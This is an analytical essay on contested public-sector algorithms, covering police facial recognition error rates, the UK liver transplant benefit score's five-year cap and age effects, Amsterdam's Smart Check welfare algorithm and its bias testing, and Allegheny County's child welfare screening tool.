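Police and campaigners could end their argument over which error rate to use by publishing both, along with the counts behind them. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) already gives most of the necessary numbers for each deployment. The first four deployments listed produced 33 alerts from about 61,000 faces, and the Met recorded none as false. Fifteen of these apparently correct alerts led to an arrest, but 14, or over 40%, led to no action, which neither error rate would show.

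The factual disagreements need new measurements. Nobody has shown how many of the possible matches lost in 2024 were right, or how reliably operators reject wrong ones. The police were in the best position to collect this evidence, but on both points they have asked the public to trust their experience. Campaigners can't use the single alert at the stations to show that the software usually gets faces wrong.

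Even complete figures would not settle how many wrongful stops are acceptable for each arrest. National police guidance says that forces should keep false alerts to "an acceptable level", and in 2025 no law specified what threshold they should use, according to Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become 'commonplace' as police use soars*. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, spent 30 minutes proving his identity to officers after a false match. Eastern Eye reports that he called the technology "stop and search on steroids", while the Met's lawyer described the intrusion on the public's privacy as "only minimal". Thompson lost his High Court challenge against the Met in April 2026.

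Opinion polls can't settle what is acceptable either. Jaffer describes a poll of Londoners, commissioned by a company called Face Int, in which 70% supported police use of facial recognition and 72% wanted the public to have a say in how police use it. But the people at greater risk may disagree with the average respondent, like the welfare claimants whom Dong and colleagues surveyed.

Some objections would apply even to a system that made no errors. Civil Liberties Australia, for example, complained that police in Western Australia had scanned people "with no reasonable suspicion whatsoever".

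## Liver transplant allocation: whether the system predicts the right thing

Britain's method of allocating donated livers led to a dispute over what a model should predict, whereas police and campaigners agree on what a wrong face match is. A model can accurately predict what its designers chose and still rank patients in an order that many of them think is wrong. Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, has offered many livers according to a Transplant Benefit Score. The score estimates how much longer a patient would live with a particular liver than without a transplant, but it counts only the first five years. A patient group objected to that limit three years before the scheme began.

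### How the score works

The score applies to livers from donors who died of a brain injury. Children, patients who will die very soon without a transplant, and a few other groups have first claim. If none of them takes the liver, a computer usually scores each adult on the national waiting list who has chronic liver disease or liver cancer and whose blood group and weight suit the donor. The patient with the highest score gets the offer, and if that patient's doctors decline it, the next patient gets it. About one liver in ten goes instead to people with less common conditions, whom the scheme ranks by waiting time.

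When a donor dies because their heart has stopped, doctors at the nearest transplant centre choose the recipient themselves, according to the charity British Liver Trust. The score therefore decides only some transplants. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 6,623 transplants from deceased donors in the first seven and a half years. The score accounted for 2,389 of them, just over a third.

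To calculate the score, take each of the 1,826 days in the next five years and estimate the probability that the patient will be alive on that day, once with this liver and once without a transplant. Adding up the probabilities gives two expected numbers of days, and

score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

The estimates come from four statistical models, which cover survival with and without a transplant for patients with and without cancer. All four use Cox regression, a standard method for estimating how much a characteristic such as age or a blood test result raises or lowers the risk of death. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* counts 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

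Not everyone would call this formula AI. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues do so in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* because it comes from data and is too complex for a doctor or patient to work through in their head. A reader commented below the article that calling Cox regression AI "is itself a kind of snake oil".

The dispute is relevant to AI whichever side is right, because anyone who builds a predictive system has to choose a target variable. This is the measurable outcome that the system predicts, and it may differ from what the builders care about. NHS Blood and Transplant wanted to increase the life-years gained from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list. Survival over five years is only a stand-in for the first aim, and even a neural network that predicted it perfectly would leave out any life-years gained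 after the fifth year.

### Why older patients score higher

A 2024 study of the score used synthetic data and the records of 1,808 patients from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh, all of whom had chronic liver disease severe enough for the waiting list. Patients aged 60 or over were no sicker on the standard severity scales than those aged 25 to 49, but their median score was almost twice as high.

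| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected days alive with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Expected days alive without one | 263 | 861 |
| Difference | 1,336 | 712 |

The older group is ahead by 624 days, of which 598 come from survival without a transplant and only 26 from survival with one. About 85% of patients are still alive five years after a transplant, so almost everyone's expected survival is close to the maximum of 1,826 days. A 30-year-old who might live for another 35 years with a new liver gets about the same credit as a 65-year-old who might live for another 12.

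As Narayanan and colleagues point out, the score therefore mostly measures how soon someone will die without a transplant. Regional centres already ranked patients by how severe their disease was, and the main argument for replacing that system was that the new one would also factor in how long people live after a transplant.

Giving older patients priority isn't necessarily a mistake. If they would live about nine months without a transplant and younger patients would live more than two years, anyone who wants to prevent deaths on the waiting list should give livers to the older patients first.

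However, survival without a transplant is hard to estimate, because nobody can observe how long recipients would have lived without one. Doctors tended to choose the sickest patients, who then left the waiting-list data when their risk of death was highest. This makes waiting look safer than it is. The statisticians' methods paper, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), describes a correction that gives extra weight to similar patients who stayed on the list. The Edinburgh researchers still warned that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data might make the predictions inaccurate.

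### What a longer horizon would change

Suppose the score counted 20 years instead of five. The table uses the study's figures for the first five years, converted from days, and invented figures for the next 15.

| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Years gained in the first five years | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Later years alive with a transplant (invented) | 5 | 10 |
| Later years alive without one (invented) | 0 | 1 |
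| Years gained over 20 years | 8.7 | 10.9 |

The younger group is now ahead. The order reverses whenever younger patients gain at least 1.7 years more than older ones after the fifth year, because the older group leads by that much at five years.

Real patients may not fit this example. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared people who had a transplant with people who didn't, over a much longer period than five years. The estimated gain in survival was 4.9 years for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 years for ages 30 to 49, 6.3 years for ages 50 to 69 and 3.7 years for patients over 70. On these figures, people in their thirties and forties gain about as much as people in their fifties and sixties, rather than half as much. The youngest adults gain less than either group, partly because they survive longer without a transplant.

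This comparison also has a cutoff that leaves out more of a young person's life, and its results may be skewed if patients who received livers differed from those who didn't. Still, it suggests that a longer time horizon would remove much of the older group's advantage but might not put the youngest patients first.

### The warning and the launch

In a 2015 response quoted by Narayanan and colleagues, a patient group told the scheme's planners that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". It also argued that a long wait does more damage to a young person's career and chances of having a family, and that younger patients "have not yet had the chance to live their lives".

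The claim about the cap was a prediction about how a formula would behave, and the planners could have tested it by calculating scores for imaginary patients of different ages. The Edinburgh study later showed that the prediction was correct. The claim about careers and families concerns what a transplant system ought to value, so no calculation could have settled it.

The planners had considered three goals, which the British Liver Trust explains to patients. Ranking by need puts the sickest people first, ranking by utility favours those who will live longest after a transplant, and ranking by benefit favours those for whom a transplant makes the most difference. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports a simulation in which ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most life-years. But if the simulation took its life-years from the same five-year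 models, it could not have shown how the cap would disadvantage younger patients.

Patients had some say. British Liver Trust's *New system for allocating livers for transplant is now live* mentions that the charity had a representative on the Liver Advisory Group, which worked on the algorithm. The cap stayed anyway, and Narayanan and colleagues could not establish why. They note that a 2024 paper by the designers listed the cap among the scheme's limitations but did not mention its effect on younger patients.

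### The cancer anomaly

A different fault appeared first. For most of the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through it. Doctors monitoring the scheme became concerned that few patients with liver cancer were getting offers, and in November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group set up a working group to update the score.

Outside researchers later showed that the score predicted longer survival on the waiting list for a patient with cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. The designers had fitted separate models to the two groups, so the error was not obvious from either model alone. To find it, someone had to enter the same hypothetical patient twice, with and without cancer, and compare the results.

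Narayanan and colleagues compare this to a model that rated people with asthma as less likely to develop complications from pneumonia. The pattern was real, but only because hospitals had been sending asthma patients to intensive care. The reader who objected to the term AI also defended the low priority for cancer. Citing a published reply, the reader argued that young patients with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That might be a reason to make some of them wait, but it's still implausible that having cancer prolongs a patient's life.

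The working group found that it had little data on patients who had waited more than two years, especially those with cancer, so the predictions changed a great deal depending on which year's patients the statisticians used as a baseline. After comparing 14 simulations, the group adopted a survival curve that it had estimated partly from other registries. The revised score, which kept the five-year cap, came into use in October 2022.

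The designers could recognise the cancer problem as a failure by their own standard, since it meant the score predicted five-year survival badly. The cap isn't a failure by that standard, because a score could predict five-year survival perfectly and still leave out the later years that younger patients stand to gain.

### Sarah Meredith's case

In November 2023 the Financial Times reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions who needed a liver. As Narayanan and colleagues retell it, she learned of the score by accident and found that her liver doctors knew little about it. Doctors could not override a score, and patients could not appeal it. When she asked the National Health Service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand.

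She then found an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who had studied the score. By entering different values, she saw that the score disadvantaged younger patients. She didn't need to understand Cox regression to discover this, just as the 2015 patient group had not needed any data.

Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that over three years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score and another 285 through other routes. These figures disprove Trivedi's claim as he put it, but judging whether younger patients had a fair chance would also require knowing how many of them were waiting and how ill they were.

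The Edinburgh study supports a more careful version of his complaint. Some older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely even though their disease was too mild to meet the waiting list's usual minimum, while many younger patients needed to be in the most urgent range to score that high. But the researchers modelled scores, mostly from one unit's patients, and did not count actual offers.

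### The designers' defence

The scheme's designers have a substantial defence. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, compared patients before and after the scheme's launch. In the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell, people survived longer from the day they joined it, and survival after a transplant did not get worse. Allen and colleagues concluded that the scheme was meeting its objectives.

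The Edinburgh researchers acknowledge another benefit. Livers moved from younger to older patients, and death rates on the waiting list became about equal across ages. If fairness means that a 65-year-old should be no more likely to die waiting than a 35-year-old, the scheme made allocation fairer.

The score may not have caused the fall in deaths, though. The scheme replaced regional sharing with a national list at the same time, which would have helped very sick patients in areas with few livers whatever formula was used to rank them. Later results are also less impressive. Before the launch, 10 to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, though the pandemic disrupted part of that period.

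The designers also say that they chose five years because longer follow-up data weren't readily available. This was a good reason for the first version, which used data taken in 2014 on transplants between 2006 and 2012. It was a weaker reason for the revision, because the statisticians then used data from April 2021 on transplants going back to 2006, and up to 15 years had passed since the earliest operations.

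Data on long waits remained scarce because most patients receive a transplant, die or leave the list within a few years. But the working group had already estimated a curve to make up for a shortage of data after the second year. It could have tried something similar after the fifth, though the predictions would have been less certain. A rough estimate of a young patient's later years may still be better than leaving those years out, which has the same effect as assuming that nobody benefits from a transplant after year five.

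### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the whole scheme in 2025 and invited evidence from patients as well as doctors. Seven patient organisations made a joint submission, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They accepted that fewer people were dying on the waiting list, but asked the reviewers to consider quality of life and survival beyond five years, re-examine the weight given to age, and publish the calculation in a form patients could understand.

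The request about quality of life is a deeper objection to the target than the complaint about the cap, because even a score with no time limit would count a day of misery on the waiting list the same as a day of good health. One patient, who waited more than three years, wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing." Another, who received a liver at 46, had itched so badly that sleep was almost impossible.

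The reviewers presented draft recommendations in September 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft, shows how far they had moved from the existing score:

- **Need:** A new score should rank patients by need, using more clinical factors than the existing severity scale and recognising that the risk of death doesn't capture need by itself.
- **Age:** The score should not use age as an unadjusted variable.
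- **Quality of life:** It should include measures of quality of life, although the reviewers acknowledged a lack of validated ones for this purpose.
- **Appeals:** Patients should be able to appeal against their priority, and the process should start immediately.

The draft also proposed a calculator that would let patients see their scores, and extra points for groups that the formula underrates.

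The draft would limit the advantage that older patients get from their age. This is not what the 2015 group wanted. That group objected that the score left out most of the years a young person would gain, and ranking by need leaves them out too. If older patients die sooner at the same level of illness, a score without age will underestimate their risk, and more of them may die waiting. The word "unadjusted" allows a compromise.

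Patients also don't all have the same interests. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors typically diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties. Because livers are scarce, a rule that gives this group more will usually give others fewer. Many of those others will be older people with good reason to prefer the existing score. Letting affected people decide would therefore still require a way to settle disputes among them.

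The review was not fully independent of the scheme's designers. Doug Thorburn, who led it, had chaired the Liver Advisory Group during the 2022 revision and co-wrote the evaluation by Allen and colleagues. He had some reason to defend the score, which makes the committee's call for major changes more persuasive.

Adoption of the review's recommendations has been slow. In November 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reported that statisticians were still studying what effects the recommendations would have. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's website still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the method in use. Patients have reason to worry about delay, since PSC Support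 cites the review's finding that some changes agreed more than five years earlier had never taken effect.

NHS Blood and Transplant will also have to decide how to judge a new scheme. Its evaluators measured the existing one mainly by deaths and survival, and mostly found that it worked. Some patients thought the scheme had the wrong target, and those results could not show whether they were right. If a new score gives more livers to people who are suffering badly but in less immediate danger, deaths on the waiting list may rise. Evaluators who use the old measures would then call the change a failure, even if it did what the patients had asked for.

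## Welfare and child protection screening: whether testing can answer an objection to the system itself

When Amsterdam proposed Smart Check, an algorithm for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, a council representing benefit recipients objected to using any such algorithm, whereas the patients who criticised the liver score wanted a better score. Unlike Australia's government, which barely tested Robodebt, Amsterdam tested Smart Check repeatedly, and it abandoned the algorithm in 2023 because of the results. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a comparable tool to screen reports of child neglect since 2016. Several evaluations of that tool were favourable, but most of the parents and caseworkers in a study of such tools opposed them.

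### What Smart Check was supposed to do

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures a city adviser gave Pulitzer Center. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening, send fewer people to investigators and find more errors among those it sent. The city projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

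The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The designers chose a type of model that shows how each input changes the score, and they left out nationality, gender and postcode. A flag did not stop anyone's benefits. According to *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's official entry in the public Algorithm Register, one employee would check the flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide on the application.

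The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn any prejudice in how caseworkers had chosen and judged them. Journalists later obtained the model and had the city run tests for them. Their reanalysis, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, identifies another weakness in the training data. Over half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city also admitted that its staff had applied the label subjectively.

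### The Participation Council's objection

City staff presented the plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop. Goelzer (2024), in *Slimme Check*, an account published on Openresearch.amsterdam, lists three concerns:

- **Discrimination:** The model treated characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk.
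- **Privacy:** Processing so much personal data to find a few irregular applications was disproportionate.
- **Democratic control:** The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without enough transparency or democratic oversight.

The council said in its letter that about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That fits the city's figures, since caseworkers flagged about 7% of people and fewer than half of the investigations found anything. Neither figure includes undetected fraud, and an incorrect application isn't always fraudulent.

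The city removed age and several other inputs, which answered part of the first concern, and carried on. Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission had all approved the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported any version because there was "too much emotion in that group". He may have been right that no version would have satisfied the council, but emotion need not be the reason. Someone who thinks the city should not profile applicants has no reason to be satisfied by a version with fewer inputs.

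### Four ways to measure the same bias

The city wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It therefore compared what share of each whole group the model wrongly flagged. This differs from the false positive rate, which counts only people who should not be flagged. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
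|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False alert share | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants do worse on the last. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others deserved investigation. These shares are far higher than in ordinary use, so the figures are more useful for comparing the two groups than for estimating anyone's actual risk.

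A system could pass the city's test and still be more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants who didn't warrant investigation than Dutch applicants who didn't. Suppose the city had lowered the wrongly flagged share of all non-Dutch applicants to 13.7%, the same as for Dutch applicants. Only 40% of non-Dutch applicants should not have been flagged, so their false positive rate would still have been 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. When groups differ in the share of applications that deserve investigation, a model that makes mistakes can't be equal on all four measures. The city had good reasons for its choice, but a benefit recipient could reasonably have preferred to compare false positive rates.

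In May 2022, two months after the Participation Council's letter, the city ran the first bias test on recent applications. Staff rechecked the ones the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team also tested the caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found them more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

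The team then reweighted the training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link the model had learned between foreign nationality and faulty applications, and the gap between Western and non-Western nationals almost vanished. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, men were still more likely to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, grew.

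Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unequal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. The pymetrics audit had the same gap. More tests could find some of these differences, but smaller groups provide less data to test.

### Two accounts of the pilot

In 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The two published accounts of the results seem to contradict each other.

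| | Account of the city's evaluation | Journalists' reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | Not given | More than under the old process |
| Accuracy | Apparently better than the old process, with fewer false positives | Flags were about as likely to be right as before |
| Bias | Inconclusive | Women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged; Dutch nationals more likely than others |

The two accounts of accuracy may use different measures. Openresearch.amsterdam describes the city's goal as reducing the *proportion* of false positives, then reports that their *number* fell. Suppose caseworkers would have flagged 100 applications, 55 of them wrongly, and the model flagged 150, 80 of them wrongly. The proportion of wrong flags would have fallen from 55% to 53%, while their number rose from 55 to 80. Both accounts can be true if the city meant the proportion. If it meant the number,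 one of them must be wrong, because flagging more applications with the same accuracy produces more mistakes.

It is also unclear what the city compared the model with. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two directly. Pulitzer Center, covering the same investigation, says a person reviewed each application alongside the model. If Lighthouse Reports is right, "better than the old process" means better than caseworkers had done with other applications at another time.

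The accounts of bias are easier to reconcile. Suppose there were 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 9% of the men and 11% of the women, so that women were wrongly flagged 22% more often. Even if the model had no real bias, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. So the journalists could have found a 22% difference in these applications while the city was unable to say whether the model would keep discriminating. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that "this is not discriminating", a demanding standard for a pilot of this size.

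The model flagged too many people, probably because its threshold was too low. It had learned from data in which most cases deserved investigation, so it overestimated the risk for ordinary applicants. A higher threshold could have corrected that. The reversal of the bias was harder to explain or correct. Reweighting had worked on one year's applications but not on the next year's, which suggests that the earlier success depended on who happened to apply.

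De Koning's team wanted another 12 months. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### The process the city went back to

The strongest reply to the Participation Council is that stopping Smart Check did not end discrimination, because it returned the first screening to caseworkers. The city's own test had found caseworkers biased against women and Dutch nationals, the same groups the model disadvantaged in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told Pulitzer Center that the city had in effect chosen a process that was also biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents.

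Berkers and Chen compare against the status quo, as Kaiser does in the mortality study. A model that flags 5% of honest applicants is an improvement if caseworkers flag 8%, and applicants who avoid an investigation benefit even if they dislike algorithms.

In Amsterdam, though, the pilot showed no clear improvement over caseworkers in either accuracy or bias, so Berkers's point is a reason to reform the caseworkers' process more than a reason to have kept Smart Check. The city has been slow to do that, and has several times postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. The City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, describes two safeguards: a second employee checks every decision on an application, and staff can take a course on working without prejudice. But the bias test had found the problem in the choice of whom to investigate,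 which is made before the second employee's check.

Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, accepted that the existing process discriminated: "But we have always said that." She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, constant demands for paperwork and the distrust that recipients face. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. A comparison between Smart Check and the caseworkers leaves out all of these alternatives.

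Amsterdam could also check welfare applicants without targeting particular people. Until 2007 it visited every applicant at home, which treated everyone alike but intruded on all of them. It could instead investigate a few applicants at random, which would spread the burden evenly, but if 3% of applications are fraudulent, about 97 of every 100 investigations would find no fraud. Targeting reduces wrongful investigations overall but gives some groups more of them. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how bad it is to be singled out.

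### What the failed pilot vindicated

The pilot supports part of the council's case. The council argued that Smart Check would restrict people's rights without adding significant value, and the pilot showed no clear value. The council also warned of discrimination, which the city could not rule out. But the council was worried about inputs like age, which the city removed before the pilot, and nobody seems to have predicted that the model would disadvantage Dutch nationals. A general warning that an algorithm may discriminate is often right because the algorithm could disadvantage so many different groups.

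The pilot could not have tested the objection to profiling itself. Even if Smart Check had halved wrongful investigations and treated every group equally, the city would still have been analysing every applicant's personal data to find a small number of faulty applications, and the council could have repeated its letter almost word for word. The pilot's failure therefore does little to confirm the objection, since success would not have refuted it.

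Deloitte and the other reviewers approved a trial, not permanent use, so the pilot's failure doesn't show that they made a mistake unless they had predicted it would succeed. The city deserves credit for running a test that the system could fail and for acting on the result. But it told city council members about the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin, and they had no vote on whether to start it.

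### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, receives reports that parents may be mistreating their children. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation when a report alleges abuse. For other reports, such as those alleging neglect or a parent's drug use, call screeners decide whether to investigate. A research review by the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024) describes how the Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps them decide.

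The developers trained the first version on nearly 77,000 reports from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 facts for each, including earlier reports and records of benefits, jail and mental health services. The tool estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years and converts it into a score from 1 to 20. If the score is 18 or higher and a child under 16 lives in the household, the default is an investigation. If it is 12 or lower and all the children are at least seven, the default is no investigation. Supervisors can override either default. Investigators never see the score, so it can't influence their conclusions.

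Removal is a proxy for harm, and it depends on the agency's own actions. A child may suffer serious harm that nobody notices, and a court may remove another child who would have been safe at home. Allegheny County DHS's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, obscures this difference by describing the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm". The page presents the tool as still in use.

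Before 2016, screeners had no such tool and searched the records themselves. According to the county, they investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. If the county used the tool's own scores to rate those reports, it assumed the screeners were wrong whenever they disagreed with the tool, so the figures do not show that the tool was more accurate.

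### The county's evaluations

The county commissioned Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford University to evaluate the tool. The first evaluation, from 2019, found that the tool increased accuracy for children whom screeners chose to investigate but "may have slightly decreased accuracy" for those they did not, as quoted in MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports*.

Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarises a second evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince. They compared about 31,000 children in reports from before the tool's introduction with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. The comparison group was children in reports of abuse, which the county had to investigate by law with or without a score. Screeners investigated slightly more children overall, but fewer low-risk and more high-risk ones. Removals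 within six months fell significantly among children the tool could affect. They fell less in the comparison group, and that drop was not statistically significant.

The evaluators took this as a sign that the tool may have reduced removals. The evidence is weaker than it seems because the comparison group was much smaller, so a similar change there could fail to reach statistical significance. The relevant test is whether the two changes differed significantly from each other, but the county's summary doesn't report that test. The later period also included the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic and other changes in policy. The share of investigated children for whom the county opened a case fell by 20%, but it also fell by 18% in the comparison group, so the tool probably had little effect on it.

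Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill reviewed the ethics of the tool and found it appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. Their conclusion therefore depends on comparing the tool with those approaches, and on accepting that predicting removals accurately is the right aim.

### Whether the tool narrows or widens the racial gap

The county says the tool reduced racial disparities, while outside researchers have found that it would increase them. Much of this disagreement comes from comparing different things. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reran an earlier analysis with corrected data from the county and calculated what would have happened between 2016 and 2018 if the tool had made every decision alone.

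| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Screeners using the tool treated the two groups about as equally as screeners had without it, and much more equally than the tool alone would have. The last row is hypothetical, because the county never proposed to let the tool decide alone. But it shows that the result depends on screeners overruling the tool, so the gap could grow if managers pressed them to follow the scores more closely.

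This analysis also shows how easily a measure of accuracy can change. In the researchers' first version, the tool alone was 51.0% accurate, compared with 46.5% for screeners using it. After the corrections, the tool alone was less accurate, at 48.4% compared with 50.4%. The researchers concluded that they could not tell from their data which was better.

The county relies more on a 2023 study by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, which used abuse reports as a comparison group. It found that the gap in investigation rates among the highest-scoring reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. The county calls this study independent of the evaluation it commissioned, but says on its own web page that Vaithianathan led the team that developed the tool and that Putnam-Hornstein was a member.

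Comparing Black and white families who have the same score is fair only if the same score means the same danger. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, and its research partners audited a 2021 version of the tool, and their report, *The Devil is in the Details*, gives reasons to doubt that it does. The tool draws on public records, and families who pay for private treatment leave fewer of them. Some inputs record whether anyone in a household has *ever* been in the county jail or eligible for certain benefits, so a family can never clear them from its record. The county's rule for labelling households would have marked 33% of Black households as high-risk, compared with 20% of others.

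Part of the difference arises because the tool scores every child but applies the highest score to the whole household. The auditors imagine three children aged 5, 10 and 15 with scores of 5, 10 and 18. If the report concerns only the five-year-old, the family still counts as high-risk because of the teenager's score. Even a child with the highest possible score has less than a 50% chance of removal.

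The auditors also retrained the model without juvenile probation records, and its AUC, the measure of ranking accuracy used for the sepsis models, fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. When they also removed mental health records and the permanent "ever" inputs, the total loss stayed below 0.01. The county could therefore give someone who objects to these inputs almost everything she asks for with very little loss of measured accuracy. It could test this on the current version.

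Families have trouble challenging any of this because neither they nor their lawyers are allowed to know the scores, according to an Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center. Fortune reported in January 2023 that the US Justice Department was examining the tool after complaints that it could discriminate against families with disabilities.

### What caseworkers and parents thought

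Call screeners, who are frontline staff, had practical complaints when Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed them for a 2022 study that the county's review describes. The screeners didn't know which data the tool used or how it weighted them, so some reran it with slightly different entries to find out. Some felt pressure to follow the scores, and they thought managers discounted their feedback.

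Staff acted more independently than these complaints suggest. In the tool's early years, supervisors overrode about a quarter of the cases it marked for mandatory investigation. During the first year, a fault made the tool display some wrong scores, which De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Screeners' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones, so they were evidently using other information.

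More recent evidence suggests that caseworkers use such tools selectively, without obeying them or rejecting them on principle. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and rarely changed a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with the tool, they said it relied too much on history and had too little information about the family's circumstances, a complaint that better data might answer.

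*Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports on seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly child welfare workers and parents whom agencies had investigated. The researchers explained how predictive tools work and asked whether agencies should use them at all. Most participants opposed the current tools because they expected the tools to make existing problems worse. Some suggested using prediction differently, for example to evaluate the agencies and their staff, or to advise teachers and others when *not* to report a family. Others wanted the money to go to families instead.

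The county's review dismisses many of these concerns, which it says "did not appear justified", and points out that the researchers did not show participants the evidence of narrower racial gaps. That is a fair criticism of the factual claims about bias, but it does not address the requests for less surveillance or more say, since neither depends on a mistaken belief about the tool.

The workshops can't show what most parents think. The researchers recruited through personal contacts and an organisation for parents who had faced investigations, and most participants lived in New York or California. Only one participant was a former foster youth, one was an adoptee, and none were under 18. Children in danger at home have the most to gain from accurate screening, but they are almost impossible to consult. A council of investigated parents would leave out these children, although both groups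 are exposed to the tool's mistakes.

### Whether better results could answer "do not build this"

The best evidence for these tools comes from a randomised trial of a similar one in Larimer County, Colorado. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that child injury hospitalisations fell by 21% when workers could use the tool. Racial gaps in investigations also narrowed, although the estimates were imprecise. The researchers want to know whether the result would hold in places with different families and staff.

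This trial bears on the parents' objection in a way that Allegheny's evaluations do not. A parent who thinks agencies remove too many children will see a tool that accurately predicts removals as a more efficient way to do something wrong. But she almost certainly agrees that fewer children should be hospitalized with injuries. To keep opposing the tool, she would have to argue that the result won't hold elsewhere, that something else would protect children as well with less intrusion, or that it is wrong for agencies to use families' records this way even to prevent those injuries.

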